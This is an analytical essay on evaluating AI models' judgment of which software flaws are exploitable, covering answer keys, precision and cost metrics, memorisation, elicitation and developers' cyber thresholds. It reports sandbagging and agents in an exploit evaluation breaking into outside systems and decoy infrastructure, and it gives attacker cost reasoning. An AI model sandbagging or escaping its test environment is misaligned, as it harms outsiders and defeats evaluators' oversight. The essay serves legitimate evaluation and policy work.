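To test exploitability judgment, testers give a model a pool of flaws, some exploitable and some not, and have it choose or rank them before it attacks any. They then compare its choices with an answer key. The key is the hardest part to get right because even an expert can misjudge a flaw, as the FreeBSD example suggests.

### What counts as a right answer

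Testers can label the flaws in three ways, and each label suits a different question.

| Label | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited in the wild | Which flaws will attackers use? | Reflects attackers' interest, and misses attacks that nobody records |
| Exploit built | Which flaws can a stated team exploit with a stated budget? | Reflects the testers' skill |
| Not exploitable | Which flaws can a defender safely ignore? | Testers can rarely prove it |

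"Exploited in the wild" is the right label for testing a forecast, such as a list of flaws to patch this month, but a poor one for testing exploitability judgment, because attackers ignore many flaws they could exploit. A model that correctly picked an easy flaw in a program with 100 users would be marked wrong if nobody attacked it. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a research review, adds that the label depends on how long the testers watch and who decides what counts as exploited. On 4 December 2026, eight OpenEMR flaws under attack were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws but not on CISA's, so a model that had picked them would have been marked right or wrong on all eight depending on the list used.

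This label also takes a long time to settle, because attackers first exploit many flaws months after publication. Testers would have to wait about a year to score a model on this month's flaws, and by then the developer would probably have replaced it.

"Exploit built" is quicker, and a working exploit is close to proof, provided someone checks which flaw it used. A failed attempt proves much less. When CVE-Genie and *FORGE* were tested on the same 603 flaws, at least one of them succeeded on 498, or 83 percent. A key based on *FORGE* alone would have marked 89 of those 498 as failures, and a key based on CVE-Genie alone would have marked 182. The two systems worked under different conditions, so 83 percent isn't the true share either, and each further method would probably add a few more.

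Testers can sometimes prove that a flaw is not exploitable, for example when no version of the program ever runs the faulty code. Usually they can only say that nobody exploited it with a certain amount of effort. An accurate label would state that effort, such as "not exploited after three systems spent $1,000 each and an expert spent two days". Shaikh similarly notes that the lowest grade in *FORGE* may mean only that the generated application never reached the faulty code.

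Ready-made datasets don't solve the problem. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on a system for finding flaws with language models, cites a study of common vulnerability datasets in which 20 to 71 percent of the labels were wrong and 17 to 99 percent of the samples were duplicates. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* cites another study that found errors in half of one well-known dataset. It also notes that researchers who collect examples from patches tend to assume every changed line was vulnerable. These labels record only whether code contains a flaw, which is easier to establish than whether anyone can exploit it.

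The test in *AEAS* (2025) comes fairly close to what is needed. The paper presents a system that recommends which published exploits are likely to work, and its developers checked the recommendations against their manual analysis. They distinguished code that achieves an attacker's aim from code that can only detect the flaw. But the test covers only exploits that already exist, and an attacker choosing among new flaws often has none to inspect.

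### Reading the score

Suppose the pool holds 200 flaws, of which 40 are exploitable. A model picks 50 as exploitable, and 30 of them are. A random choice of 50 would include about 10 exploitable flaws, so the model found three times as many. Its efficiency (precision) is 30/50, or 60 percent, and its coverage (recall) is 30/40, or 75 percent.

What this judgment is worth depends on the price of an attempt. The table assumes that every attempt on an exploitable flaw succeeds.

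| Cost of one attempt | Flaws tried | Total cost | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | All 200 | $100,000 | 40 | $2,500 |
| $500 | The 50 picks | $25,000 | 30 | $833 |
| $5 | All 200 | $1,000 | 40 | $25 |
| $5 | The 50 picks | $250 | 30 | $8.33 |

Using the model's judgment cuts the cost per exploit by two thirds at either price, which saves $1,667 per exploit at $500 an attempt but less than $17 at $5 an attempt. The model's picks also leave out 10 exploitable flaws. Finding them means trying the 150 rejected flaws, which costs $7,500 per extra exploit at the higher price and $75 at the lower one. An attacker who values an exploit at $1,000 should therefore try only the model's picks at $500 an attempt, but try every flaw at $5.

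Judging also costs money. If the model spends $2.50 studying each of the 200 flaws, that adds $500 to the total. At $5 an attempt, trying only the flaws it picks would then cost $25 per exploit, the same as trying all 200.

Both prices are realistic in 2026. Agents triggered known Linux flaws for $4 to $5 each, while Mythos Preview's attempts to take full control of Windows cost about $750 per flaw, averaged over all 21. So judgment has already lost most of its monetary value for simple attacks, but not for the most difficult ones.

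Even with cheap attempts, there are situations in which trying everything is a bad plan:

- Time may be short. If an attempt takes four hours and the attacker can run ten at once, 200 attempts take 80 hours and 50 take 20. CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws falls between the two.
- Attempts on live systems can alert defenders. If each one has a 1 percent chance of giving the attacker away, the chance of discovery is about 87 percent after 200 attempts and 40 percent after 50. Attempts in the attacker's own laboratory carry no such risk.
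- A laboratory can't show which real targets have the settings an attack needs, the obstacle that stopped the DeepSeek agent.

### Measures that a single count misses

A count of right and wrong picks doesn't show the order in which the model would try them. Two models might each find 30 exploitable flaws in 50 picks, one with nine in its first ten picks and the other with only four. An attacker with time for ten attempts would find more than twice as many exploitable flaws with the first model. Testers can show this difference by reporting efficiency for the first 10, 20 and 50 picks, along with the area under the precision-recall curve. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* describes a similar measure for forecasts, the number of exploited flaws that a system places near the top of the queue.

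Calibration matters when the model gives probabilities. If an exploit is worth $2,000 and an attempt costs $500, an attempt is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 25 percent. Suppose a model gives each flaw in a group a 60 percent chance of being exploitable, but only 20 percent are. An attacker who relied on the model would lose an average of $100 per attempt, even if the model had ranked all the flaws in the right order. The language models that leaned towards alarming answers to SSVC questions might well overestimate exploitability in this way.

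As with EPSS, efficiency also depends on the share of exploitable flaws in the pool. In the example, the model wrongly picked 20 of the 160 flaws that were not exploitable, or 12.5 percent. At the same error rates, in a pool of 10,000 flaws of which only 200 are exploitable, it would pick 150 of the 200 and 1,225 of the others. Its efficiency would fall from 60 percent to 11 percent. A result from a pool that testers filled with promising flaws therefore can't be applied directly to a month of CVEs.

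Exploits per dollar is the measure closest to an attacker's interests. In the example, at $500 an attempt, trying everything yields 0.4 exploits per $1,000 and trying only the picks yields 1.2. But this measure depends on skill at writing exploits as well as judgment. To isolate judgment, testers could give one exploit-writing system several lists of 50 flaws, chosen by the model, by human experts, by EPSS and at random, and count the exploits from each list. They would also have to attempt every flaw that no list included, which Anthropic did not do in its test on 100 Linux flaws.

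Trying to exploit every flaw in the pool costs as much as having no judgment about which to try. A test with 200 flaws costs about $1,000 at $5 an attempt and $100,000 at $500, before any repeats. So tests are cheapest when attempts are cheap, which is also when judgment is worth least to attackers.

Mistakes in the key can also distort the score. Suppose the testers manage to exploit only 24 of the 30 exploitable flaws that the model picked. The model's measured efficiency drops from 60 to 48 percent, although its choices are the same. Its measured coverage stays near 75 percent if the testers also miss a fifth of the exploitable flaws it rejected. If they miss more than a fifth of those, because the flaws that are hard for the model are also hard for the testers, measured coverage will be too high.

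### What can make the result misleading

**Memory of known flaws.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI worried the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Using new flaws is the best way to keep memory from affecting the score, but their "exploited in the wild" labels take months to settle. Testers who want that label can record the model's ranking on the day a flaw appears, keep it unchanged, and score it a year later.

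A quick extra check is to give the model only the CVE numbers. They contain almost no information about the flaws, so a model that still picks well must be relying on memorized information. During the main test, the model should have no access to current websites, because it could look up CISA's list.

Testers who develop their prompts on one half of a dataset and score the model on the other should put all the flaws in a software package in the same half. Otherwise, some of what they learn about a package carries over to the scoring half. In the CVE-Genie dataset, 536 of the 841 flaws share a package with another flaw.

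**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable tools and prompts and enough attempts. A model that sees only a CVE description may look like a poor judge when it would do well with the patch and a machine to experiment on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

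A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will respond with elicitation that overcomes the problem or will assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capability. Deliberately bad ratings look just like honest mistakes, so a judgment test needs a check for sandbagging. Testers could ask the model to exploit flaws it had rated as hopeless. If it often succeeded quickly, they should distrust the ratings.

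Safeguards also complicate elicitation. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit-writing with the special access it gives approved defenders. Ordinary users would get lower scores because the model refuses many such requests. The score without refusals is the better guide to what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards, while the score with refusals shows what an ordinary account provides.

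Real targets often have protections that test machines lack, so the answer key should label each flaw for a stated configuration. Ideally, it should give one label for the default settings and another for a setup with the defences a careful owner would switch on. A model that judges real targets well should change its picks between the two.

The test environment also needs protection from the model. A judgment test includes flaws that probably can't be exploited, and a model that fails to exploit one may look for another way to score. OpenAI reports that agents running the ExploitGym evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and surrounded them with decoy infrastructure. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56 percent of the runs, and Astra never did. Such break-ins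 can harm outsiders, and an agent that steals an answer would get an "exploit built" label without building an exploit.

A score of 60 percent means little without a baseline for what people and simple rules achieve on the same pool. Beating EPSS would be a low bar, because *FORGE* triggered about the same share of flaws at every EPSS level. Experienced exploit writers with a fixed number of hours would be a much better comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes controlled trials in which some people get an AI model and others get only ordinary tools such as search engines. Such a trial could show whether a novice with the model picks exploitable flaws as well as an expert without it.

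The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, uses Log4Shell as an example. A jailbreak that helped someone find that flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same help today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Small samples make the score less precise. In the example, 30 right picks out of 50 give an efficiency of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 72 percent. A pool of 20 flaws with the same proportions would have 4 exploitable flaws and 5 picks, 3 of them right. The interval would then run from about 23 to 88 percent, and picking at random would do at least as well about 3 percent of the time. OpenAI's new set of browser flaws had 20 entries, which may be enough to show a large gap in exploit writing but would be too few to compare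 two good judges. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, bases its cyber rating on 50 hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular, which measure how well a model finds flaws rather than how well it chooses among them.

### Where developers set their cyber thresholds

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. The evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds and found that most are variations on two abilities: enabling people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help.

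| Developer | Main cyber threshold, in short | Wording closest to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find new flaws and automate their exploitation | "high-value" flaws |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | None |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network, or reliably exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch | None |
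| Microsoft | Helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | "generic target identification", at a lower level |
| OpenAI, High level | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | "operationally relevant" flaws |

Anthropic is missing from the table because its main policy no longer has a cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company postponed a decision on one, then dropped the category in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The company still tests for hacking ability, and it assesses cyber offence in tiers under a separate framework for complying with a California law.

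None of these thresholds measures a model's ability to choose which flaws to exploit. Amazon's and OpenAI's come closest, because somebody has to decide which flaws are "high-value" or "operationally relevant". But a model would still meet either threshold if a person had chosen the flaws. Microsoft mentions finding targets, though only in generic terms and at its medium level.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests using knowledge questions, hacking puzzles and expert attempts to misuse the model. It sets the threshold at helping a non-expert, whereas Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), refers to someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking. A test of how well the model helps its user choose which flaws to exploit could give different results for these two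 kinds of user.

OpenAI's Critical level, the one above High, has the most detailed public record. A model reaches it by developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that this was enough reason to tighten its controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. Its published evidence included the ExploitBench scores and two expert-led assessments, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks. Astra must have chosen among possible flaws to do this, but OpenAI published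 no measure of how well it chose.

### Should selection skill count?

One argument for counting it comes from how risk analysts estimate harm. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm of each success. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 20 percent succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage, the total is $2 million. A model that picks flaws as well as the one in the scoring example would raise the success rate to 60 percent and the damage to $6 million, even if its exploits were no better than before. Anterola and colleagues hold the harm per success fixed in their main calculations, so these would miss the added harm from a model that also steers attackers to more valuable targets, though their general formula allows for it.

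Choosing which flaws to exploit may also be the skill that novices lack most. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the steps that now hold attackers back, and Grossman argues that this choice is the main one. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale partly reflects this idea. It gives a jailbreak a lower score if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to sort it, because the attacker still supplies the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. However, the scale rates ways around a model's safeguards, not the model itself.

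One argument against a separate threshold for selection is that the skill saves an attacker only a few dollars where an attempt costs $5. Where attempts are expensive, testing an attack from start to finish already tests selection along with everything else. A separate threshold would also be hard to set, because efficiency depends on the pool, and Anterola and colleagues already find that outsiders can't easily compare or audit the existing thresholds. Selection might not count as a new danger either. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would not have been possible with tools available in about 2021, and the first public version of EPSS dates from that year.

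The most serious objection is that defenders need the same skill, and probably need it more. A request to rank a company's unpatched flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the company or from someone planning to attack it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how much they favour attackers, and aims to block exploit development but not patch management. Ranking flaws by exploitability falls between the two. If a threshold led developers to refuse such requests, attackers could switch to open-weight models, while many defenders would lose a tool they rely on.

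That objection is a much stronger argument against blocking the skill than against measuring it. As a reasonable compromise, developers could publish selection scores as part of the evidence for their existing thresholds, without adding a separate limit that triggers refusals. Defenders could use the scores too, but they would read them differently. An attacker may be satisfied with 30 exploits from 50 attempts, but a company that patched only those 50 flaws would leave open the 10 exploitable ones the model missed. A model good enough to help an attacker may therefore not be good enough for a defender to rely on.
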